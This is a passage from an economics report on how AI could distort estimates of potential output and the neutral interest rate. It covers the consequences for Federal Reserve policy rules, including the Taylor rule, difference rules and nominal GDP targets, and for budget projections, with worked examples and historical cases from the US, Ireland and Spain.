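That is roughly 0.5 or 0.6 points a year, at least five times CBO's allowance for AI. The result depends on the assumed 30 percent, which is hard to measure and would probably change as people used AI for less suitable tasks. Still, regular data on hours would let an authority check the adoption part of its forecast every few months instead of waiting years for productivity data.

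The share of working hours that are AI-assisted will become a less useful measure if AI starts to replace people rather than assist them. When an AI system handles a customer's complaint alone, nobody works an AI-assisted hour, so the share could level off or even fall while AI does more of the economy's work. Payments for AI services and data centres' electricity use would still rise, which is a good reason to track all three measures.

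### An economy with idle offices and full data centres

Suppose an economy has two equal sectors. Office services depend on people, and computing services depend on data centres. Some office workers are idle because customers have switched to AI, and every data centre is full. Inflation is 2 percent.

| Sector | Capacity | Output | Gap | Demand after 30 units of extra spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
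| Office services | 500 | 470 | −6% | 485 |
| Computing services | 500 | 500 | 0 | 515 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | −3% | 1,000 |

The gap for the whole economy is −3 percent, and the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 2.5 percent instead of 4 percent. Suppose the lower rate raises spending by 30 units, enough to close the gap, and customers split the extra spending equally between the sectors. Office output rises to 485, which still leaves 3 percent of its capacity idle. Customers want 515 units of computing, but the data centres can supply only 500. If customers buy 1 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price, computing prices have to rise by 3 percent, which adds about 1.5 points to overall inflation.

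Total output reaches only 985 and inflation is higher, so on the standard definition potential output was much closer to 970 than to 1,000. The idle office workers could produce 30 more units, but general spending cannot employ them without also bidding up the price of computing. A government could use more of this capacity by hiring them directly than a central bank could, because the central bank has only one interest rate for both sectors.

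The result could be better or worse than in the table, depending on how easily people can replace computing. If office workers need computing power for everything they do, the idle workers can't be employed while data centres are full, and potential output is 970. If people and computing are good substitutes, some customers would go back to people when computing prices rose. A 3 percent rise in the price of computing relative to labour would raise the use of labour relative to computing by about 6 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 2, but by only 1.5 percent if it is 0.5.

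An authority could estimate separate gaps for sectors with different limits, such as office services, construction, electricity and computing, and ask where extra spending would go. This is difficult because sectors buy from each other and workers can move between them, so the capacity of one depends on the others. Estimates for a few broad sectors would probably be enough to warn of the problem in the table, and would be easier to check than dozens of uncertain estimates for small sectors.

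### Combining signals and publishing their errors

The usual way to combine estimates is to give more weight to those with smaller past errors. Suppose a filter puts the output gap at −2 percent with a typical error of 1.8 points, and a survey of firms puts it at +1 percent with a typical error of 1.2 points. Weighting each by one over its squared error gives the survey about 69 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate is

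0.31 × (−2) + 0.69 × 1 = +0.1 percent

Combining signals helps most when their errors have different causes. If the two errors are unrelated, the combination's typical error is 1.0 point, but if their correlation is 0.8, it is 1.3 points, which is worse than the survey alone. Payrolls, vacancies and unemployment could all give a false impression of slack if AI reduced hiring, so together they provide much less information than three independent signals. Adding chip rental prices or electricity use would probably help more than adding another labour-market measure.

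Money and Banking proposes that the Federal Reserve regularly publish such evidence, including unit costs where firms use AI most and hiring by exposure to AI. It also recommends that the Fed say in advance which evidence would change its view of AI. With each estimate of potential output, u* and the neutral rate, the Fed would publish the average size of past revisions and the periods when the sign was wrong.

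Some of the data already exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes updated figures on employment by experience and exposure to AI in its *Canaries dashboard*. Monroe (2026) describes what data US government agencies collect about AI in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*.

Choosing the measures in advance matters because a reasonable change in method can be mistaken for a change in the labor market. The first version of the ADP study used data to July 2025 and reported a 13 percent decline for young workers, after a statistical adjustment for changes at individual firms. The simpler comparison that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer gives 15 percent for the same data. A reader who compared the original 13 percent with the current 19 percent would think the shortfall had grown by 6 points in a year, but on a consistent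 measure it grew by 4.

There is almost no record of how accurate the newest signals are. Economists can test a filter on decades of old data, but there are no earlier AI booms on which to test the share of AI-assisted hours. Authorities would first have to keep every initial estimate and later compare it with revised data and subsequent inflation. That takes years of uninterrupted collection, which is not guaranteed. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of what experts expect from AI, depends on private funding and is due to end in 2028.

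## How can interest rates be set when the gap is uncertain?

Under the Taylor rule, a three-point error in the estimated output gap moves the interest rate by 1.5 points. A central bank can reduce this effect by reacting less to the gap or by following a rule that ignores the gap's level. Both approaches would have helped in the past, but they depend on an estimate of trend growth, which AI may be changing.

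### What each mistake costs

Suppose AI raises potential and actual output by 3 percent, but the central bank doesn't notice the rise in potential. It estimates an output gap of +3 percent when the true gap is zero, and raises its interest rate by 1.5 points. Output falls back towards the old estimate of potential. The bank thinks it has stopped the economy from overheating, but the economy is now producing about 3 percent less than it could, which for the United States would be a loss of more than $900 billion a year.

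If a central bank underestimates potential output and sets interest rates too high, only falling inflation would reveal the mistake, and inflation might fall very slowly. If each percentage point of slack lowers inflation by 0.1 points a year, three points of slack would lower it by only 0.6 points over two years, and people could easily attribute that to cheaper oil. High interest rates would also discourage firms from buying new equipment, which would lower true potential output and make the bank's estimate look more accurate than it was.

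The opposite mistake is to count on a gain in potential output that never arrives. The bank estimates a gap of −3 percent when the true gap is zero, sets its rate 1.5 points too low, and lets inflation build. Money and Banking suggests this could happen if an investment boom raises measured productivity for a while and then disappoints. The damage would be worse if people stopped expecting inflation to return to target. Newsquawk's *FOMC MINUTES* (2026) reports that most members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee thought this could happen after several years of inflation above 2 percent.

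A change in trend growth is more complicated, because it can also change the neutral interest rate. Suppose trend growth rises by one percentage point, output keeps up with potential, and the neutral rate also rises by one percentage point. The table shows the errors a central bank would make if it followed the Taylor rule without noticing these changes.

| Years after the change | Error in the gap | Rate error from the gap | Rate error from the neutral rate | Total rate error |
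| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +2 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | +3 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +5 | +2.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

The interest rate is too low at first and becomes too high only after two years. If households and firms do not yet expect faster growth, the neutral rate has not risen and the interest rate is too high from the start. Much of the argument about AI and interest rates therefore depends on whether people already expect faster growth.

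### Reacting less to a noisy estimate

Suppose a central bank wants to move its rate by 0.5 points for each point of the true output gap, but has only a noisy estimate of it. If the errors are unrelated to the true gap and average zero, its best guess is

true gap = estimated gap / (1 + n²)

where n is the typical error divided by the typical gap. For the Federal Reserve staff's estimates from 1994 to 2006, n was 0.53 or 0.92, depending on whether the 2008 or the 2016 figures count as final. The bank should then move its rate by 0.39 or 0.27 points for each point of estimated gap, instead of 0.5.

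Economists often justify such caution with a result that William Brainard published in 1967, but Brainard was concerned with uncertainty about the effects of policy. Suppose the bank knows the gap, and a one-point change in its rate moves output by b percent on average, with a standard deviation of s. To keep the expected squared miss as small as possible, it should change the rate by

gap × b / (b² + s²)

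If the expected effect of a rate change, b, is 1 and its standard deviation, s, is 0.5, the bank should make 80 percent of the change it would make if it were certain of the effect, because a larger change would make the outcome more uncertain. When only the gap is uncertain, the bank should respond fully to its best guess of the gap, which is smaller than the raw estimate.

AI may add to both kinds of uncertainty. Rugaber (2026) writes in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* that higher interest rates won't easily reduce the price pressure from AI construction. If AI companies expect very high returns, an extra half a percentage point on their borrowing costs may hardly matter to them. Brainard's result would call for caution if the central bank didn't know how strongly these companies would respond, but if it knew the response would be weak, it would need to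 change rates by more.

The 1970s offer some support for reacting less to the gap. *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) estimated how the Federal Reserve responded to its own staff's forecasts before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. The Fed responded strongly to forecast inflation in both periods, but much less to the output gap after 1979. Inflation then became lower and more stable. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the weaker response, because the average error in the gap estimates also shrank.

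If a central bank reacts less to the estimated output gap, it also responds less to a real recession. Lowering the coefficient on the gap from 0.5 to 0.25 means that a lasting three-point error in the estimate moves long-run inflation by 1.5 points instead of 3. But if output really is 6 percent below potential, the bank cuts its rate by only 1.5 points instead of 3.

Changing interest rates slowly gives even less protection against errors in the output gap. In the equation Orphanides estimated, each quarter's rate is a weighted average of the previous quarter's rate and the rate the rule prescribes. With a weight of 0.8 on the previous rate, a lasting three-point error in the gap moves the interest rate by 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.9 points within a year and 1.4 points within three years. Such errors have often lasted more than three years.

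### Reacting to changes in activity

Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams proposed a difference rule, which sets the change in the interest rate instead of its level. Their version uses the change in unemployment. A similar rule for output, applied once a year, is

change in rate = 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × (output growth − potential growth)

The rule doesn't require estimates of the level of potential output or the neutral rate. If the neutral rate rises without the central bank knowing, inflation stays above 2 percent and the interest rate keeps rising until it is high enough. Under the Taylor rule, by contrast, an estimate of the neutral rate that is one percentage point too low leaves inflation 2 points above target for as long as the error lasts.

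Orphanides and Williams tested rules in a model in which the central bank misjudges the natural rate of unemployment and the neutral rate. According to Money and Banking's summary, underestimating these errors does substantially more harm than overestimating them, and rules designed for small errors perform particularly badly. This is a good argument for difference rules during rapid automation, when nobody knows how large the errors will be.

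The change in the gap is easier to measure than its level because a constant error cancels out. Orphanides found in 1999 that real-time errors in the change were about a tenth as large as errors in the level. The advantage is smaller when errors are less persistent. Orphanides and van Norden tested eight methods and found that the correlation between one quarter's error and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. At 0.96, the error in the quarterly change is typically 28 percent as large as the error in the level. At 0.80, it is 63 percent as large.

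The rule also still contains potential growth. Suppose the bank underestimates it by one point. Output can then grow one point faster than the bank thinks sustainable, year after year, and the rate keeps rising until lower inflation offsets the error:

0 = 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × 1, so inflation = 1 percent

Using unemployment instead of output removes potential growth from the formula, but requires assuming that the natural rate of unemployment is constant. If AI displaced workers and raised the natural rate, the bank would cut its interest rate even though slack had not increased.

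Another weakness of a difference rule is that it starts from last year's rate, even if that rate was wrong. If the rate was 2 points too low, the bank corrects the mistake only after the low rate has caused inflation or unusually fast growth.

Carl Walsh's speed-limit policy, published in 2003, applies the same idea to a central bank's goals. The bank tries to stabilise inflation and the change in the output gap, so it aims for output to grow at about the same rate as potential. Walsh proposed this mainly for its effect on firms' expectations, not because the gap is hard to measure. After a rise in costs has pushed inflation up and output below potential, a bank with a speed limit closes the gap more slowly than one that tries to stabilise the level of the gap. Firms then expect demand to stay weak for longer, so they raise their prices less now. The benefit is small if firms base their expectations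 mostly on past inflation. The bank also still has to know how fast potential output is growing.

### Targeting nominal GDP

Nominal GDP is the value of output at current prices, so its growth is roughly real growth plus inflation. A central bank that targets nominal GDP growth of 4 percent a year doesn't need to estimate the output gap. If potential output grows by 2 percent, inflation averages 2 percent. If AI raises potential growth to 3 percent, inflation falls to 1 percent even if nobody recognises the change.

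A nominal GDP target avoids some problems with measuring AI. If statisticians mistake better software for higher prices, they overstate inflation and understate real growth by the same amount, so nominal GDP does not change. But nominal GDP still leaves out free chatbots, and statisticians may revise it when they get later data.

A central bank that wants inflation to average 2 percent has to use an estimate of trend growth to choose its target for nominal GDP growth. Very fast growth would make a fixed target hard to keep. Money and Banking notes that some economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast annual growth above 10 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At 10 percent real growth, meeting a 4 percent target would require prices to fall by about 6 percent a year.

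The table compares the policies when a central bank underestimates trend growth by one percentage point for five years. For the Taylor rule, it shows where inflation would settle if the gap error then stayed at 5 percentage points and the neutral rate had not changed.

| Policy | Needs the level of potential? | Needs the neutral rate? | Inflation after the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor rule | Yes | Yes | −3% |
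| Taylor rule with half the response to the gap | Yes | Yes | −0.5% |
| Difference rule | No | No | 1% |
| Nominal GDP growth target of 4% | No | No | 1% |

The last two policies limit the damage if a central bank fails to notice that trend growth has accelerated, so they are safer than the Taylor rule if AI changes trend growth. A central bank with a nominal GDP target would still have to choose an interest rate to achieve it, and the forecasts it uses to do so could depend on an estimate of the output gap.

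### Does AI justify lower interest rates?

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026, argued before taking office that AI would lower inflation, and cited the 1990s as a precedent. He later told Congress that AI resembled earlier positive technology shocks but was probably more significant, FedScoop reports. The argument for acting early is that productivity data take years to confirm a change in trend, so a central bank that waits for proof may hold back a boom that could have raised wages and employment.

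After the Federal Reserve cut rates in December 2025, Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, also suggested that productivity might help reconcile solid growth and persistent inflation with a weak labour market, according to Reuters. A month later, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*, several officials expected faster productivity growth to lower inflation, but most warned that progress towards 2 percent inflation might be slower than people expected.

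Others at the Federal Reserve see AI as a reason for higher rates, or at least not as a reason for lower ones. Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) quotes the governor Michael Barr, who said in February that the AI boom "is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". It also reports that the vice chair, Philip Jefferson, had made a related argument about persistent productivity gains. Lisa Cook, the governor who warned that unemployment caused by AI might not be slack, voted in October for a higher rate.

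Musalem wants clear evidence that productivity is lowering inflation before cutting rates. The central bank can still cut later if the productivity gains arrive, but inflation could stay high if it cuts first and they don't. Musalem also rejects the argument that lower rates would offset their own effect on inflation by encouraging firms to invest in AI. That would require AI to raise productivity as hoped, monetary policy to have a meaningful effect on AI investment, and the public to keep believing that inflation will return to target.

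The bank can't recover output lost while it waits. But the 1990s support Musalem's position better than Warsh's earlier one. Falling inflation was a large part of the evidence for faster productivity growth when Greenspan argued against raising rates, whereas inflation has been rising in 2026. Williams adds that in simulations Federal Reserve staff prepared in early 2000, faster productivity growth raised demand more than supply in the near term, so real interest rates had to rise sooner.

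Warsh has been more cautious as chairman. In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) treated a sustained rise in productivity as an open question. He said the Federal Reserve can "only infer" the supply side of the economy, and that economists do not know enough to rely on a simple formula such as the Taylor rule. He also said wage growth had not been a reliable indicator of future inflation for a very long time. If so, it would be difficult to repeat Greenspan's inference, which started from wages.

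### What the Federal Reserve has decided

The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026, the first increase in more than three years according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). In October it kept the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent by ten votes to two. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) shows that the committee called productivity growth strong but still considered inflation too high. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed minutes* that nearly all officials expected to raise the rate by a quarter point in December, and two mentioned a possible half-point increase.

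In their September projections, 12 officials expected one more rate increase in 2026, four expected the equivalent of two, and two expected none. The median projection showed no cuts in 2027. *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026), a summary by the consultancy EY, finds it inconsistent that officials expected stronger growth and higher inflation alongside tighter policy and weaker productivity growth. The projections make more sense if officials thought output was rising faster than potential, which is a reason to tighten.

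The Taylor rule shows how much the uncertain gap matters to these decisions. Consumer price inflation on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure was 3.7 percent when Warsh spoke in August. With an output gap of +0.6 percent, the figure that Okun's law gives for November, the rule prescribes

1 + 1.5 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 6.9 percent

The actual rate is about 3.9 percent. The rule would prescribe that rate only if the output gap were −5.3 percent, which is hard to believe with unemployment at 4.0 percent.

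The case for higher rates is less certain under other assumptions. Some of the inflation comes from energy and tariffs. If underlying inflation is 3 percent and the neutral rate is 1 percent, the middle of the Bank of Canada's range, a gap of only −1.2 percent would justify the current rate. That is 1.8 points below the Okun estimate, and past estimates have been wrong by more than that. However, Warsh's speech suggests that energy and tariffs are not the only causes of the inflation. Prices had risen by more than 3 percent over the year for 54 percent of the goods and services in the index, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic.

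A difference rule also implies higher rates. If output grew for a year at the third quarter's 3.4 percent and inflation stayed at 3.7 percent, the rate would rise by 1.5 points under CBO's estimate of 2.1 percent potential growth. If AI had raised potential growth to 3.4 percent, the rate would still rise by 0.85 points.

### The Productivity and Jobs Task Force

The Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026) reports that Warsh announced five task forces in June 2026 to review the Federal Reserve's work. The Productivity and Jobs Task Force studies the economic effects of new technologies, including AI. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Charles Jones and Asha Sharma of Microsoft. Jones's work on weak links suggests slow gains at first. He is on leave at Anthropic,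 so all three leaders have ties to companies with a financial interest in AI, which is a reason to make the evidence behind their advice public.

The Federal Reserve Board and the San Francisco Fed scheduled a conference on the economic effects of new technologies for 16 November (San Francisco Fed, *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference*, 2026). *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (EconoTimes, 2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes disagreement about how far AI will change jobs and growth. Andreessen said that regulation in fields such as health care, education and housing could limit both job losses and productivity gains. Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan said that 72 percent of current tasks appeared exposed to AI, software and some robotics, but that firms were adopting AI more slowly than it was improving.

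If 72 percent of tasks accounted for 72 percent of GDP, the Bank of Canada's formula would give a TFP gain of about 0.5 points a year, compared with the bank's figure of 0.2. The task force has not reached a conclusion about interest rates. Warsh said in August that its recommendations would come later and would not affect current decisions.

### Naming the evidence in advance

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz propose that the Federal Reserve say in advance which evidence would change its view of AI. Officials would then find it harder to pick whichever figures support the interest rate they already want. This would be useful while President Trump is demanding lower rates and AI is a convenient argument for them.

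It is difficult to choose evidence that arrives in time to guide interest rates. Productivity growth is too erratic to confirm a new trend quickly. The share of working hours in which people use AI would respond sooner, but it can't show whether AI is adding more to supply than to demand. A better condition for lowering rates would be that output is growing faster than its old trend while inflation is falling towards 2 percent. The Federal Reserve should also specify what evidence would lead it to lower its estimate of potential output, such as AI investment falling while inflation stays high.

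Warsh might object that such a list is a form of forward guidance, the practice of telling markets what the central bank will probably do. He argued in his speech that guidance in 2021 may have slowed the response to high inflation. Naming evidence does not commit the bank to a particular rate, but investors would probably treat an exact threshold as a promise. The Federal Reserve could avoid this by publishing the measures and the direction in which each would change its estimates, without setting thresholds.

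Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also want the Federal Reserve to move cautiously now and decisively once the evidence distinguishes between the possible futures. The evidence may never become that clear, because each new quarter of data changes the probabilities only slightly. If the harm from an error rises with its square, the best interest rate is the average of the rates for each case, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the right rate is 3 percent if AI has raised trend growth and 4 percent if it has not. With a 25 percent probability of faster growth, the Federal Reserve should choose 3.75 percent and adjust it as the probability changes.

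The committee will be able to discuss these questions in 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reports that one of the committee's eight meetings that year will deal only with strategy, and that Warsh does not expect a vote on interest rates at that meeting.

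## What happens to budgets built on a wrong estimate?

A government that overestimates potential output expects tax revenue that never arrives, and may cut taxes or raise spending as a result. If it underestimates potential output, it may cut services unnecessarily. These mistakes are harder to undo than a wrong interest rate, because a central bank can change its rate at the next meeting, while tax cuts and pension promises usually last until a parliament votes to end them.

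### The structural balance

Economists calculate the structural budget balance, the balance a government would have at potential output, as a percentage of GDP:

structural balance = actual balance − sensitivity × output gap

The sensitivity is how much the budget balance improves, in percentage points of GDP, when output rises by 1 percent relative to potential. Tax revenue also rises by about 1 percent, so its share of GDP stays about the same. Most spending does not change, so its share of GDP falls. If a government spends half of GDP, that share falls by about half a point, so the sensitivity is about 0.5, which is typical of European countries.

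Suppose such a government has a deficit of 3 percent of GDP, and its economists estimate an output gap of −3 percent. The structural balance is

−3 − 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 percent of GDP

Suppose a government runs a deficit of 3 percent of GDP and estimates that output is 3 percent below potential. Half of the deficit seems to come from the weak economy and should disappear in the recovery. If output is actually at potential, the whole deficit is structural, and the three-point error in the gap has understated the structural deficit by 1.5 percent of GDP.

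AI could cause the opposite error. If AI raised both actual and potential output by 3 percent and economists missed the rise in potential, they would report a gap of +3 percent and a structural deficit of 4.5 percent. A government that targets the structural balance might then cut spending by 1.5 percent of GDP to remove a deficit that did not exist.

The US federal budget is less sensitive to errors in the output gap because the federal government spends a smaller share of GDP. CBO (2026) puts federal spending at 23.3 percent of GDP this year, so a three-point error in the gap would misstate the balance by about 0.7 percent of GDP, or $220 billion. Errors in the growth of potential output affect US budgets more because they accumulate over ten-year projections.

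### The American surplus that disappeared

In January 2001, CBO projected that federal surpluses would total $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011 and that by 2006 the government would be able to pay off all the debt available for redemption. CBO assumed that labour productivity would keep growing by about 2.7 percent a year, treating most of the acceleration of the late 1990s as permanent.

The government instead ran deficits totalling $6.2 trillion. The table shows how CBO (2011) divided the $11.8 trillion difference.

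| Cause | Effect on the ten-year balance |
| --- | --- |
| Tax cuts and other laws affecting revenue | −$2.8 trillion |
| New laws on annually approved spending, including defence | −$2.9 trillion |
| New laws on benefits and other automatic spending | −$1.4 trillion |
| Interest on the borrowing these laws required | −$1.4 trillion |
| Economic and technical errors in projected revenue | −$3.4 trillion |
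| Economic and technical errors in projected spending | +$0.1 trillion |

New laws account for 72 percent of the miss and forecasting errors for 28 percent. If Congress had passed no new laws, the budget would still have run a surplus of about $2.3 trillion despite the errors. The split is approximate because CBO never updated its original cost estimates for each law. For example, it still counts the 2008 bank rescue as costing $189 billion, although by 2011 it expected the true cost to be $19 billion.

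A simple overestimate of potential growth does not seem to explain the forecasting errors. They cost $372 billion in 2003, shrank to $11 billion in 2007 during the housing boom, and then cost $1.9 trillion in the three years after the financial crisis. Labonte (2006), in *The Federal Budget*, separated economic from technical errors for 2001 to 2006 and found that weaker economic conditions explained only about a tenth of the shift to deficit. CBO had projected growth of 3.1 percent a year for 2003 to 2005, and actual growth was 3.2 percent.

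Technical errors explained about three-tenths. They came mostly from revenue, which was lower than expected every year from 2002 to 2006, even after allowing for the tax cuts. During the boom, taxes had risen from 11.5 to 14.5 percent of taxable personal income, partly because investors were selling shares at large profits and partly because high incomes grew fastest. CBO expected the share to rise further, reaching 15.5 percent in 2011. A forecaster who got GDP right could still have been badly wrong about the budget by assuming that a boom's unusually high tax revenue would last.

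The wrong projection probably also influenced the laws. On 25 January 2001, six days before CBO published it in full, Greenspan discussed the rising surpluses with the Senate's budget committee (*Outlook for the federal budget and implications for fiscal policy*, 2001). *Greenspan Backs Tax Cuts as Way to Trim Surplus*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that lawmakers on both sides thought his testimony greatly improved the chances of a large tax cut. He also told the senators that the economy had probably stopped growing.

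A year later, CBO had lowered its ten-year surplus projection by $4.0 trillion, according to CBPP (2002), a Washington research group. New laws accounted for 60 percent of the reduction, changes to the economic forecast for 23 percent, and technical changes for 16 percent.

CBO had warned that its projections for the economy rested on "very limited information about just a few years' increased growth of productivity". It also published a pessimistic scenario, in which growth returned to its pre-1995 trend and tax revenue fell relative to income. Its optimistic and pessimistic scenarios generally changed the ten-year surplus by $3 trillion to $4 trillion, and the actual forecasting errors totaled $3.3 trillion. Congress passed the tax cuts despite having a reasonable estimate of how wrong the projection could be.

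### Ireland and Spain before 2008

Ireland had a budget surplus of almost 3 percent of GDP in 2006, and Spain had surpluses of about 2 percent in 2006 and 2007. Both had much less public debt than Germany. Official estimates at the time put their output close to potential, so the surpluses looked structural. By 2009 Spain had a deficit of about 11 percent of GDP, and Ireland had one of about 14 percent.

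Later estimates showed that output in both countries had been well above potential before the crisis, because the construction boom could not last. But correcting the output gap explains only part of what happened. If Spain's true gap in 2007 was +4 percent, its structural balance was

2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0

That would have been a warning, but not of a deficit as large as 11 percent. Much of the rest of the deficit arose because revenue from taxes on house sales, new homes and capital gains, which had grown far faster than GDP, collapsed. A fixed sensitivity of 0.5 misses this because it assumes that revenue rises and falls in line with output. The recession and the cost of responding to it also added to the deficits, so the weakness hidden in the 2007 budget explains only part of the 2009 figure.

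AI could produce a similar boom in revenue if soaring share prices led investors to sell at large profits. A government could then overestimate its structural balance even if its estimate of potential output were accurate.

### Cutting potential after a recession

After the 2007–09 recession, official forecasters made the opposite mistake by cutting their estimates of potential output as actual output fell. This made the remaining slack look small and structural deficits look large. Official estimates respond to temporary shocks as well as lasting ones, so a cut is weak evidence that the economy has permanently lost capacity. Coibion and colleagues used a method designed to separate the two kinds of shock and found a smaller fall in US potential output than the official estimates showed.

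Under rules based on the structural balance, this error can reinforce itself. Suppose output is 6 percent below potential, but economists estimate that it is only 2 percent below. The government has a deficit of 5 percent of GDP and a structural deficit target of 2 percent. If the budget balance has a sensitivity of 0.5 to the output gap, the true structural deficit is already 2 percent, but the official estimate is 4 percent.

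1. The government cuts spending by 2 percent of GDP to meet the target. If each euro of cuts lowers output by a euro, output falls by 2 percent.
2. The weaker economy costs the government 1 percent of GDP, so the deficit falls only from 5 to 4 percent.
3. Economists attribute half of the fall in output to lower potential, so their estimated gap widens only from −2 to −3 percent. They now put the structural deficit at 2.5 percent.

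The true output gap is now −8 percent, so the structural budget is balanced, but the government still seems to miss its target and has to cut again.

In the euro area, economists argued for years over whether something like this was happening. In 2013, when about a quarter of Spain's labour force was unemployed, the European Commission estimated the country's natural rate of unemployment at more than 20 percent. In 2019 Robin Brooks, then chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, started what he called a campaign against nonsense output gaps. He objected especially to estimates that Italy's output was close to potential, even though about 10 percent of the country's labour force was unemployed and output was still lower than in 2007.

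Commission officials replied that Italy's productivity had stagnated since long before the crisis, so its old growth trend was a poor guide to what it could produce. They also noted that the member states had agreed on the method. Later data partly supported both sides. Italian unemployment fell to about 6 percent, with inflation below 2 percent in 2025, so there was more slack in the labour market than the Commission thought. But productivity stayed weak, as the officials had said it would. Spain's unemployment rate fell to about 11 percent, so a natural rate above 20 percent looks very implausible.

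The same could happen after an AI investment bust. Some of the fall in potential output would be real, because chips wear out quickly. Economists would find it hard to separate this loss from a temporary fall in demand.

### What faster growth would do to American debt

CBO projects that US GDP will grow by 1.8 percent a year after 2026, including a small allowance for AI. AEI notes that the Trump administration expects 3.0 percent. Other forecasters are closer to CBO. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* reports that Federal Reserve officials projected 2.0 percent for 2027 and 1.9 percent for 2028, compared with the administration's 3.1 percent for both years. Still, 3 percent is not absurd, since economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 3.3 percent by 2030 if AI progress is rapid.

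Ten years of growth at 3.0 instead of 1.8 percent would make GDP in 2036 larger by a factor of

1.03¹⁰ / 1.018¹⁰ = 1.124

With CBO's inflation figures, that puts GDP in 2036 at about $52.7 trillion instead of $46.8 trillion. If revenue stayed at CBO's projected share of GDP, the government would collect about $5.0 trillion more over the decade and save about $0.6 trillion in interest, assuming a 4 percent interest rate. Debt in 2036 would be $50.6 trillion instead of $56.2 trillion, or 96 percent of GDP instead of 120 percent.

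That calculation keeps interest rates and all other spending at CBO's projections. The table relaxes these assumptions. In the rows with higher interest rates, the average rate on federal debt rises steadily until it is 1.2 percentage points higher after ten years, matching the rise in growth.

| Growth | Spending other than interest | Interest rates | Debt in 2036 (% of GDP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
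| 1.8% | As CBO projects | As CBO projects | 120 |
| 3.0% | As CBO projects | As CBO projects | 96 |
| 3.0% | As CBO projects | Higher | 102 |
| 3.0% | Grows with GDP | As CBO projects | 108 |
| 3.0% | Grows with GDP | Higher | 114 |

So the same growth could reduce debt by 24 points of GDP or by only 6. The reason is clear from a standard approximation:

change in debt ratio ≈ primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

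With debt at about 100 percent of GDP, each extra percentage point of growth lowers the debt ratio by about a point a year, but a one-point rise in the average interest rate on the debt cancels this. In 2001 debt was only about 30 percent of GDP, so higher interest rates would have raised the ratio much less.

The administration's projection is more favourable than any of these. *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, compares it with CBO's. The White House budget office projects debt of 92 percent of GDP in 2035, against CBO's 118 percent. It also expects the interest rate on ten-year government bonds to fall to 3.3 percent, while CBO expects 4.4 percent. Most economists would expect faster growth to push interest rates up, though rates could still fall if, for example, foreign investors bought more American bonds.

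Congress might spend the gains before they arrive. If it passed tax cuts that used up the whole $5.6 trillion and growth then stayed at 1.8 percent, debt would reach 132 percent of GDP in 2036.

Smaller changes in growth also matter. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official budget forecasts, lowered its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent a year. That change alone cut projected tax revenue for 2029–30 by about £16 billion, but higher forecasts for wages and prices more than made up for the loss. AI might bring the reverse, with faster productivity growth but weak wages.

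### Does extra output bring in the usual revenue?

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modelled the federal budget over ten years. They found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. But effects specific to AI could take back more than half of the gain:

- Better medicine would let people live longer and collect pensions and health benefits for more years.
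- Some displaced workers would need income support.
- Income would move from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Higher interest rates would make the debt more expensive.
- An arms race in AI could increase defence spending.

Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that in the disruptive scenarios there could be 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 and about 6 million fewer people working. Defence would cost over $350 billion more over the decade. Higher interest rates would add only about $60 billion to interest costs by 2036, which seems low because it is equivalent to about 0.1 percentage points on the average interest rate on $56 trillion of debt.

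For the effect of lower taxes on capital, the most detailed calculation is by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*. The top rates of tax do not explain why capital pays less. Companies pay 21 percent on their profits, and shareholders then pay up to 23.8 percent on their gains. Someone who paid both in full would pay

1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.238) = 40 percent

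which is more than the top income tax rate of 37 percent. But shareholders can put off the tax on gains until they sell, and their heirs may never pay it. Retirement accounts and charities also own a lot of shares, and companies can deduct much of what they invest.

Dynan and colleagues therefore put the tax rate at 10 percent for income from new investments that only just cover their costs, and at 28 percent for income from existing assets and unusually high profits. They assume that AI's extra capital income is split evenly between the two, which gives an average of 19 percent, and lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. The richest fifth of households, who receive all the extra income in this scenario, pay 25.9 percent of their total income in tax.

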